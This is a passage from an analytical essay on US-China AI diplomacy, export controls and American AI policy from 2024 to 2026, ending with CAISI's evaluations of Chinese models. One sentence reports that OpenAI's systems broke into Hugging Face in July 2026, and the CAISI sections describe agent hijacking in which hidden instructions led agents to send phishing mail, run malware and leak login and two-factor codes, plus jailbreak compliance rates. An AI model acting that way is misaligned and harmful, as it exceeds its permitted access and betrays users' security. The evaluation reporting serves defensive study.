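The American election explains the end of the talks better than it explains the delay. A week after Geneva, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from the Singaporean international studies school RSIS, warned that a Trump administration might suspend them. Chinese officials had a reason to wait and see who won. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese government and Chinese companies already had little confidence in American regulation, because it rested on voluntary commitments and an executive order that might not survive the election. Trump won on 5 November, and according to Asia Society neither the Geneva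 channel nor Center's post outlasted the change of government. But nearly five months passed between Sullivan's visit and the inauguration, which was enough time for another meeting if either government had badly wanted one. Wider quarrels can't have helped, as China had suspended separate talks with the United States on nuclear arms control in July, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan.

All of these probably mattered. The Chinese couldn't get chips in Geneva and the Americans didn't get the detailed conversation they wanted, so neither government had much reason to resume talks quickly. Then the election removed the American officials who might have tried again.

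### One sentence in Lima

Biden and Xi held their last meeting of Biden's presidency in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to consider the risks carefully and "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary also included the nuclear point, so the two leaders almost certainly agreed to it. But each government published its own text, and neither leader signed anything.

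The State Department had already pressed China and Russia to match the US declaration that only people would decide on the use of nuclear weapons, according to TechCentral. In May, a White House official declined to tell Radio Free Asia and other outlets whether such a pledge was likely in Geneva. China had never made such a statement before Lima, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). When a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing's position had moved, he replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

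Sullivan was fairly modest about the result, calling it a basic principle to build on, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried that in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about nuclear weapons or AI. He also admitted that he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

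Sceptics are right that the two presidents promised not to do something neither was going to do, but the statement still had some value because it put China on record for the first time. A Chinese officer who opposes automating the launch decision can now cite his own president. The United States had already made this commitment in 2022 and gained nothing by repeating it.

### What the sentence covers

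The sentence requires a person to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It doesn't cover the information that person receives, the time available to check it, or the machinery that carries out the order. It doesn't mention AI, but it appears in a paragraph about AI, and Sullivan explained it as being about AI.

The largest gap in the Lima sentence is early warning. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as launches. Petrov's job was to assess warnings and report them to his superiors, and he had no authority to fire anything. A government could replace every officer in his position with software and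 still comply with the Lima sentence, as long as a person gave the final order.

Decision-support software creates a similar problem higher in the chain of command. It could estimate how many missiles would survive if a leader waited, rank the possible responses and recommend one. Suppose the leader has ten minutes, no other source of information and a system that has performed well in every exercise. If he approves the recommendation, a human has technically made the decision but has added very little to it. The danger is greater for a country that plans to launch as soon as its sensors detect an attack, and the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is moving towards that posture. RSIS also cites estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads in 2021 to 500 in January 2024, compared with 3,708 for the United States.

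The sentence also leaves out AI in conventional forces. For example, if one country used AI to find the other's nuclear submarines, the other might fear losing its deterrent and feel pressure to fire first, even if people controlled every launch.

American policy was already broader than this, and so was a text that China had recently turned down.

| Text | Who accepted it | Human control of the decision | Human control of the information behind it |
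|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | The United States | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | About 60 governments, but not China | Yes | Yes |
| US framework on AI in national security, October 2024 | The United States | Yes | Yes |
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | The United States and China | Yes | No |

The first three texts require human involvement in actions critical to "informing" and carrying out a decision on nuclear use. The Seoul blueprint came from a conference on military AI that China attended, and a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan why Beijing had refused it but later agreed to the Lima statement. He said that only the Chinese could answer. China may have been willing to promise that a person would decide on nuclear use, but not that people would run its early-warning systems. It may also have preferred a sentence it had negotiated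 directly with Washington to a document written mostly by American allies.

### How anyone could check

China-US Focus had already pointed out in June that parallel statements by the two governments would be hard to verify and enforce. The usual kind of inspection is close to impossible because satellites cannot see the software in a command bunker, and governments guard their nuclear command systems extremely closely. A rival who understood those systems could try to disable them. Even if inspectors could read the code, engineers could change it the day after the inspectors left.

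Some weaker checks are available. Each government could publish the orders that put the principle into practice, as the United States has partly done. In December 2024 Congress also made it US policy, through the annual defence act, that AI shouldn't weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a President's nuclear orders. Officers could brief one another on how many people have to act before a launch and which steps need a physical key or switch, since physical controls are easier to demonstrate than software. After a false alarm, each side could explain what its people and its software had done. Intelligence agencies would also do their own checking.

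None of this would detect a government determined to cheat. But cheating is unlikely, because few leaders want to give up the decision to launch, and Xi has spent his time in office tightening his personal control of the armed forces. A promise to keep people in charge of early warning would be more valuable but much harder to keep, because shorter warning times give both militaries a reason to automate. In mid-2026, before the two governments reached an understanding on military AI, Asia Society still described the Lima sentence as their only concrete understanding on AI.

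### The National Security Memorandum

On 24 October 2024, three weeks before the Lima meeting, Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. The memorandum, which Executive Order 14110 had called for, told the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments how to use AI and protect the American lead in it. The accompanying framework, shown in the table above, also banned or restricted other uses of AI, so the administration was placing stricter limits on its own agencies than it was asking China to accept.

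The memorandum combined safety testing with competition. It made the AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies that agreed to have their models tested, and set a goal of testing at least two frontier models within 180 days, before their release. The National Security Agency was to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department was to look at nuclear and radiological risks. At the same time, the White House announced that it was making foreign operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority. The public text mostly refers to "competitors" without naming China. A classified annex deals with adversaries' use of AI, so outsiders can't know how much of the plan was about China.

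Sullivan said in a speech that day that the United States should always be willing to discuss AI with China. The memorandum also gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting AI norms abroad, including guidance on dealing with competitors. The deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Biden left office. The administration asked for this strategy after it had already held its talks with China, which lends some support to Hass's complaint about preparation.

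### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States kept tightening its chip controls after the Lima meeting. On 2 December 2024, BIS restricted exports to China of the fast memory that AI chips depend on and added 140 organisations to its Entity List. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier rules had restricted exports of advanced chips to China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule required a licence for exports to every country, with exceptions that sorted countries into three groups, soon called tiers.

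| Tier | Countries | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Few restrictions | Few restrictions |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland and Saudi Arabia | A national cap, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies | Licence needed |
| 3 | About two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China and Russia, plus Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

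BIS expressed the cap for each Tier 2 country as a total processing performance of 790 million for all the chips it could receive from 2025 to 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap works out as:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

A buyer could also order up to about 1,700 of these chips a year without the order counting toward the cap. Governments could double their cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security. In effect, the administration was offering dozens of countries more chips in return for safeguards, a trade it had refused to consider with China. It treated China differently because it feared that the Chinese government itself would use the chips, while in Tier 2 countries it mainly feared smuggling and remote access by Chinese companies.

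The control on model weights was new. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Biden's executive order had used for reporting. BIS argued that such models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. In Geneva, the Americans had described the misuse of advanced models as a shared risk, and BIS now cited it as a reason to keep the models away from China.

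Open-weight models were exempt because a licence can't stop people from downloading a public file. BIS also exempted any closed model weaker than the strongest open one, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. A Chinese company could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing an open model that was strong enough.

Nvidia called the rule misguided and warned that it would push buyers towards foreign suppliers. European Union officials objected that it split their single market between two tiers, and China's Commerce Ministry said it violated international trade rules. Supporters, including Anthropic, thought that without the rule Chinese companies would keep getting chips through third countries. BIS had already complained about this practice in 2023.

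Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. It argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with Tier 2 countries. The caps and the control on weights therefore never took practical effect.

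## The change of course on safety norms, 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the notes to the federal code in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Developers no longer had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations or report the results of their safety tests. The administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule almost four months later.

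Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, his own AI policy. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is less than two pages long and sets one goal, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The word "risk" does not appear in it, and "safe" appears only where it cites the title of Biden's order. Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

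A review like this can leave many policies in place. An office that tested models could survive if officials decided that testing helped the United States stay ahead, which is roughly what happened to the AI Safety Institute. Trump's order didn't mention the National Security Memorandum of October 2024 or human control of nuclear weapons. The memorandum presumably fell within the review, since Biden's order had called for it, but the new order did not withdraw the American position on nuclear launch decisions.

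### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance told other governments about the change at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, but about "AI opportunity", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American technology the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI and protecting workers. He added that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", which Hodges (2025) notes with approval in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

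Vance was much more specific about foreign threats. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", according to a transcript on Grabien. He also warned that countries which partner with authoritarian regimes chain themselves to an "authoritarian master". He didn't name a country in that passage, but his examples of cheap, subsidised technology were surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, which China exports on a large scale. Vance repeated at length the accusation that Washington had been making to Beijing since 2022, but he left out the shared risk that it had also been raising.

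The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 countries and regional blocs that signed, including China. The signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other things, a phrase the United States had put before the United Nations a year earlier. Reuters reported that American officials did not immediately explain the refusal. According to CSIS, they reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity and diversity.

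Britain also refused to sign, partly for the opposite reason. A spokesman for the prime minister said the text did not sufficiently address national security "and the challenge that AI poses to it" (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit*). A government could therefore reject the Paris declaration because it cared about frontier risk, so the American refusal alone is weak evidence that Washington had stopped worrying about dangerous models. Vance's speech is better evidence. The American refusal still gave China an easy diplomatic win. Both governments had signed at Bletchley, but in Paris Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing could offer to help set global rules while the Americans stayed out. Signing committed Beijing to very little, because the declaration created no legal duties.

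### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had no power to limit developers, and it tested their models only with their agreement.

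The new mandate differs from the old one mostly in what the staff look for and whom they serve abroad.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2023 to 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Understand the risks of AI and advise on reducing them | Help industry harness and secure commercial AI |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
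| Dangers named for testing | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act maliciously or build other dangerous models on their own | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Foreign models | Not a central task | Compare American and adversary systems, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Work abroad | Build a network of safety institutes with other governments | Oppose "burdensome" foreign rules and secure American dominance of standards |

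The change in the third row matters most for frontier risk. Under Biden's National Security Memorandum, the institute had to test whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models that could. Lutnick's list leaves out these abilities, which people worried about loss of control watch most closely. The words "such as" allow CAISI to test for them anyway, but the "demonstrable" standard is hard to apply to them. Showing that a future model would escape supervision is much harder than showing that a current one explains how to make a nerve agent.

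Most outside observers thought the institute had survived. FedScoop judged its primary role to be "more or less the same", and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported a shift towards the potential of commercial AI, alongside continued work on safety and vulnerabilities. Carvao (2025) found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick promised both to hold AI systems to national security standards and to stop such standards from limiting innovators. The most likely explanation is that he wanted to keep the testing but drop the word "safety", which the administration associated with regulation and political correctness.

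### What the Action Plan asked for

On 23 July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had ordered in January. It begins by saying that the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and most of its recommendations aim to win that race through faster permits for data centres, more electricity and fewer rules. But it also describes frontier risk in more detail than Vance's speech would have suggested.

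America's AI Action Plan said that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI was to test for these dangers with the developers and other agencies. The plan also said that because America leads, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon possess. This gives even a government that cares only about rivalry a reason to test its own companies' models. If an American model can help a novice make a pathogen, the Pentagon should probably expect a Chinese model that can do the same some months later.

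The administration wanted to go further than Biden had on biosecurity. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA by post, and a careful supplier compares each order with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. Under Biden's 2024 framework, suppliers could attest that they did this. The Action Plan called for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation", and would require every institution with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen properly. It also proposed that suppliers share data about suspicious customers, since someone refused by one company could go to another, or split a dangerous sequence into several innocent-looking orders. The purchasing requirement is one of the few binding safety rules the administration proposed, although it would apply to buyers of DNA rather than AI developers.

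The plan also backed research on interpretability, control and robustness, which safety researchers had long wanted the government to fund. Interpretability research tries to work out why a model produces a given output, control research looks for ways to keep a model within limits even if it misbehaves, and robustness research tries to make models resist inputs designed to fool them. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative military technology, was to lead a programme on all three with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The stated reason was that officers can't rely on a system in combat if they can't predict what it will do. The same research would also help with the risk of losing control of AI systems.

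The administration also wanted federal agencies to prepare for AI failures. It proposed adding AI to the government's standard procedures for responding to cyber incidents, and creating a centre where companies that run power grids and other infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats. These measures were domestic, and the plan does not propose warning foreign governments of incidents or holding talks with China.

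The plan presented China as a rival and a bad influence. It objected that the United Nations, the G7, the International Telecommunication Union and other bodies had proposed burdensome rules and "vague 'codes of conduct'", and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directed the State and Commerce departments to use American influence in these bodies to "counter authoritarian influence". Technical standards can matter a great deal because governments often write them into purchasing rules. But it's hard to counter Chinese influence in a negotiation while refusing to join the resulting agreement, as the United States had done in Paris. Three days after the plan came out, Premier Li Qiang used a conference in Shanghai to propose a new world organisation for AI cooperation.

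The recommendation on open-weight models is harder to reconcile with the concern about weapons. The plan encourages American companies to publish such models because businesses and researchers around the world might otherwise build on foreign ones. It leaves the decision to release "fundamentally up to the developer". A test that finds a dangerous ability before release is useful only if someone then withholds the model, and developers cannot recall an open model once they have published it.

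In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) was enthusiastic about the section on testing frontier models, but warned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. The plan consists of recommendations and places no duty on developers.

### Two statements at the United Nations

In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump promised an American-led campaign to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with the help of an "AI verification system" (quoted in Fluegel, 2025). The convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, and both the United States and China belong to it. It has no inspectors, partly because the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025) observed that the speech seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification,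 though its title suggests it found little substance in the offer.

Trump did not explain how the system would work. AI could plausibly read scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, and pick out laboratories whose activity doesn't match what their governments declare. But the equipment for growing a pathogen is also used to make vaccines, so a suspicious pattern usually has an innocent explanation. If the world had 10,000 relevant laboratories and five of them worked on weapons, a system that caught all five and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 100 false alarms. Someone would have to visit those sites, and the convention gives nobody the power to do so.

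The next day Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected any attempt by international bodies to claim "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* adds that he dismissed concern about existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity) as an "ideological fixation". He offered other countries American technology to build their own "sovereign AI ecosystems".

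The UN had hardly any of the control over AI that Kratsios was rejecting. Its new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session the next day, let governments state their views but gave no one control over anything. His supporters would answer that such a body is easier to stop at the start. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised him for making clear that the UN would not dictate American policy. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* complained that the UN could hardly make progress on governing AI when one of the two AI superpowers rejected the idea. Axios (2025) raised a more practical concern, that the United States may not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster if one happens.

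Trump's proposal to use AI to enforce a treaty doesn't strictly contradict Kratsios's objection to treaties that govern AI, but the two would conflict in practice. Other governments would accept an AI system's findings about their laboratories only if they trusted whoever trained it, knew what data it used and could challenge its mistakes. China would ask for all of that, and meeting those conditions would mean agreeing on international rules for at least one AI system.

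Kratsios's wording in New York also left room for talks between Washington and Beijing, because it concerned international bodies. He was blunter at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Even this does not necessarily rule out a bilateral understanding, but a Chinese official could reasonably have wondered whether one was possible.

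### The December order

The administration's distrust of regulation extended to state laws. In July it wrote in the Action Plan that Washington should not interfere with states' "prudent laws", although it wanted to steer some federal money away from states with burdensome ones. Trump took a harder line on 11 December in his order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he called Biden's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a light national standard for Congress to pass in their place.

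The Senate had already rejected a similar idea that summer, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A President can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the state laws would stay in force unless a court or Congress overrode them. The most important one for frontier risk was California's, signed in September 2025. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report serious safety incidents, and the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Trump had abolished a federal reporting duty with the same threshold in January. Although his administration disliked California's law, by the end of the year it was the best American example of a binding norm for frontier developers.

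### Would rules hand the lead to China?

The administration defended all of this with an argument about China. It argued that whoever has the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the greatest military and economic benefits. In its view, because American rules slow only companies under American jurisdiction, heavy regulation would give China the lead, and a world that runs on Chinese AI would be less free and less safe for Americans. Vance added that "overregulation" would deter the risk-taking that a new industrial revolution needs. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed his speech as a case for "permissionless innovation", in which companies can try new things without prior approval.

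This argument is partly right, since a rule that kept an American company from training a model would not stop a Chinese one, and a lead of months could disappear quickly. But its strength depends on how burdensome the rules are. The order that Trump revoked had required reports, which a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could easily afford, and there is little public evidence that it delayed any model. Beijing also regulated Chinese developers, and had required security assessments of some public chatbots since 2023. Vance's best examples of burdensome rules were European, and those also apply to Chinese companies that sell in Europe.

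Critics replied that a lead without safeguards doesn't remove the risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement that Adamson and Madhani quote. He wanted democracies to stay ahead of China, but he also wanted governments to deal with the dangers of AI and didn't think the race was a reason to neglect them. There is a good argument for his view in the Action Plan. If American models give a preview of the risks, as the plan suggests, then the most dangerous model at any moment is probably American, and the United States will face each new danger first. Someone could steal that model, or it could fail while its own developer is running it, as OpenAI's systems did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face.

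A lead gives a country time, and the two sides mostly disagree about how to use it. A country six months ahead could take several weeks to test a model and fix the problems it finds and still be ahead, or it could use all of that time to build the next model. The administration funded testing but gave no one the authority to require a delay, so the decision remained with the companies, each of which had American as well as Chinese rivals to worry about.

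### The testing that survived

CAISI kept the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and continued to test the safety of their systems. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker could have combined the flaws with other techniques to take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

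In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) still described CAISI as a body that "tests and evaluates the most advanced American and foreign AI models". CAISI's work on foreign models had grown, and it published its first assessments of Chinese models in the autumn of 2025. It could also still work on classified threats, because Lutnick had told it to coordinate with the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies while leading the unclassified evaluations itself.

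After January 2025, however, the federal government could no longer require companies to report large training runs, and CAISI could test models only when developers invited it to. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 was also voluntary. American officials who wanted to discuss testing with China could offer expertise, but they could no longer cite a federal law or order requiring American developers to use it.

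## Chinese models, cyber espionage and chip sales as security questions, 2025 to early 2026

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. On many tests of mathematics and programming, R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model at the time, and DeepSeek published the weights for anyone to download. A week later, American shares lost $1 trillion in value, according to *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake-up call* (Nolan, 2025).

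Much of the alarm was about one number. DeepSeek said it had spent $5.58 million on computing power to train V3, the model on which it built R1. It had used 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

DeepSeek said this figure covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier experiments, salaries and the cost of buying chips. The chips were Nvidia H800s, so DeepSeek had apparently trained V3 on hardware that the United States allowed China to buy until October 2023.

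Trump was fairly relaxed about DeepSeek. He called it a "wake-up call" for American companies, but Nolan reports that he also thought a cheaper way of building AI could be good for the United States. His press secretary said the National Security Council was "looking into" the security implications, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). TechNode's *US investigates DeepSeek over national security concerns* (2025) reports that the Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek's products "in any capacity".

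### What Congress and the State Department alleged

Congress was much more worried. On 29 January the two leaders of the House Select Committee on China (2025), one from each party, asked the White House to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip, which was still legal to sell to China. They also wanted to stop federal agencies from buying systems based on Chinese models, and to keep such systems out of critical infrastructure. The two congressmen disagreed with commentators who were already citing DeepSeek's success as evidence that export controls didn't work. They said that DeepSeek's founder had called the chip embargo a major obstacle, and that the H800 showed how slowly Washington updated its rules.

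In April 2025, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". The committee accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers as Chinese law requires, relying on tens of thousands of restricted chips, and copying American models. Officials pressed the copying charge much harder in 2026. The committee also quoted an unnamed American AI executive who put the US lead at about three months, when others in the industry were claiming 18 months.

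The claim about data is the best supported, because DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores users' information on servers in China, and Chinese law can compel a company to hand such information over. The Chinese government answered that it had never required companies to collect or store data illegally, which doesn't address what they must do with data they collect legally. The risk comes from DeepSeek's app and website. An American company that downloads the model's weights and runs them on its own computers doesn't have to send anything to DeepSeek.

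The evidence on military use is thinner. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official said the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. Reuters couldn't verify the records. A mention might also mean only that an army office wanted software that runs DeepSeek's free model, though the official said the company's help went further.

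The same official said DeepSeek had large numbers of Nvidia's H100, which the United States had never allowed China to buy freely, and had tried to obtain chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The official wouldn't say whether the attempt had succeeded. Nvidia said its own review had found lawfully acquired H800s. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had some H100s, but far fewer than the 50,000 one American executive had claimed. At the time, the US government had not put DeepSeek on any trade blacklist, which is a little surprising if it was confident in the anonymous official's claims.

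### What CAISI found in September 2025

CAISI produced much better evidence on how DeepSeek's models behave. On 30 September 2025 it published a comparison of three of them (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that CAISI used 19 public and private benchmarks.

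| Question | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | V3.1 was behind on almost every benchmark | The best one solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks |
| Cost of similar results | V3.1 was the baseline | One model was 35 per cent cheaper on average |
| Agent hijacking | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely to obey planted instructions | Frontier models were the baseline |
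| Malicious requests, with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 answered 94 per cent | They answered 8 per cent |
| Misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many | They were the baseline |

The capability gap depended heavily on the task. In scores CAISI later published, DeepSeek's V3.1 got 89.0 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, against 90.2 for the best American model, and 40 per cent on a set of hacking exercises, against 73.5. DeepSeek was therefore almost level at answering questions but far behind at long practical tasks in which a model has to take many steps without going wrong.

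Agent hijacking affects models that act for a user, for example by reading email and operating software. An attacker hides an instruction in something the agent will read, and a vulnerable agent follows it. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away login details. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one of these tests DeepSeek's R1 tried to pass on two-factor security codes in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the American models.

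A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that a model answers when it would otherwise refuse. CAISI used a well-known type to ask for help with openly harmful tasks. Users can strip the refusals out of an open-weight model anyway, so their fragility matters less than the figures suggest, though it matters a great deal to a business that puts the model in a customer service product and assumes it will refuse harmful requests.

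The rates for political narratives were lower than "four times as many" may suggest. Ticong reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading party claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. CAISI ran the weights on its own machines, so the slant came from the model's training, and a company that downloads the model gets it too.

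Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST also acknowledged in its announcement that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January. Many developers evidently cared more about having a free model they could modify than about the weaknesses CAISI had found.

### Who chose the comparison

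The Commerce Department, which promotes American technology, chose the models, designed some of the tests and announced which models did better. The Action Plan had asked CAISI to look for foreign influence and security flaws in Chinese systems, so it was looking for faults only in the Chinese systems. It compared a single Chinese developer with the strongest American models and left out Alibaba and Moonshot AI, whose models were also widely used. *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) pointed out that DeepSeek released a newer version, V3.2, in the same week.

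The cost finding is the weakest because it depends on one comparison. The American model that cost 35 per cent less than DeepSeek was GPT-5-mini, a small, cheap model, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). A company choosing between DeepSeek and the full GPT-5 might have found DeepSeek much cheaper.

The censorship result has a different weakness. No standard test for censorship existed, so CAISI wrote one that checked models' answers for the Communist Party's claims. That test can detect whether DeepSeek leans towards Beijing, but not whether American models lean towards Washington.

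The security comparison was also slightly unequal, because CAISI tested DeepSeek's bare weights, while most American models run with extra filters around them. But the gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too large to be explained by filters or a convenient choice of models. CAISI did not test the data that DeepSeek's app sends to China, which was what officials had first complained about, and it did not report a hidden backdoor in the weights.

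### The stronger models of 2026

CAISI answered some of these criticisms in later reports, and its assessment of Chinese AI changed. In December 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The model repeated about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, so a foreign user might barely notice the censorship.

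The next major report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out in May 2026. CAISI (2026) fixed its benchmarks before it saw any results, and included private ones that no developer could have trained on. It also used a stated rule to pick an American model for the cost comparison. This time DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent below the American model's to 41 per cent above. CAISI's decision to publish this result suggests that it was not only trying to make American companies look good.

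CAISI combined the benchmark scores with a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and estimates the model's chance of success, p, as:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has an even chance of completing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 completes half the time.

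CAISI converts a gap in points into a gap in time by finding the American model that first reached the same level. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. According to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, DeepSeek's own paper put the gap at three to six months, and other estimates are near seven. So the three-month estimate from the executive in the House report was probably too short for the models of 2026, and 18 months was far too long.

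The gap looked smaller by the summer. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched an American model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from about four months earlier in hacking. CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. It was also harder to hijack than other open-weight models, and none of the publicly known attacks CAISI tried on it succeeded. The general conclusion from the 2025 evidence, that Chinese models are easy to hijack, no longer applied to all of them.

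GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks to develop working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI noted that these figures understate the danger because it tested only what users can get by prompting.

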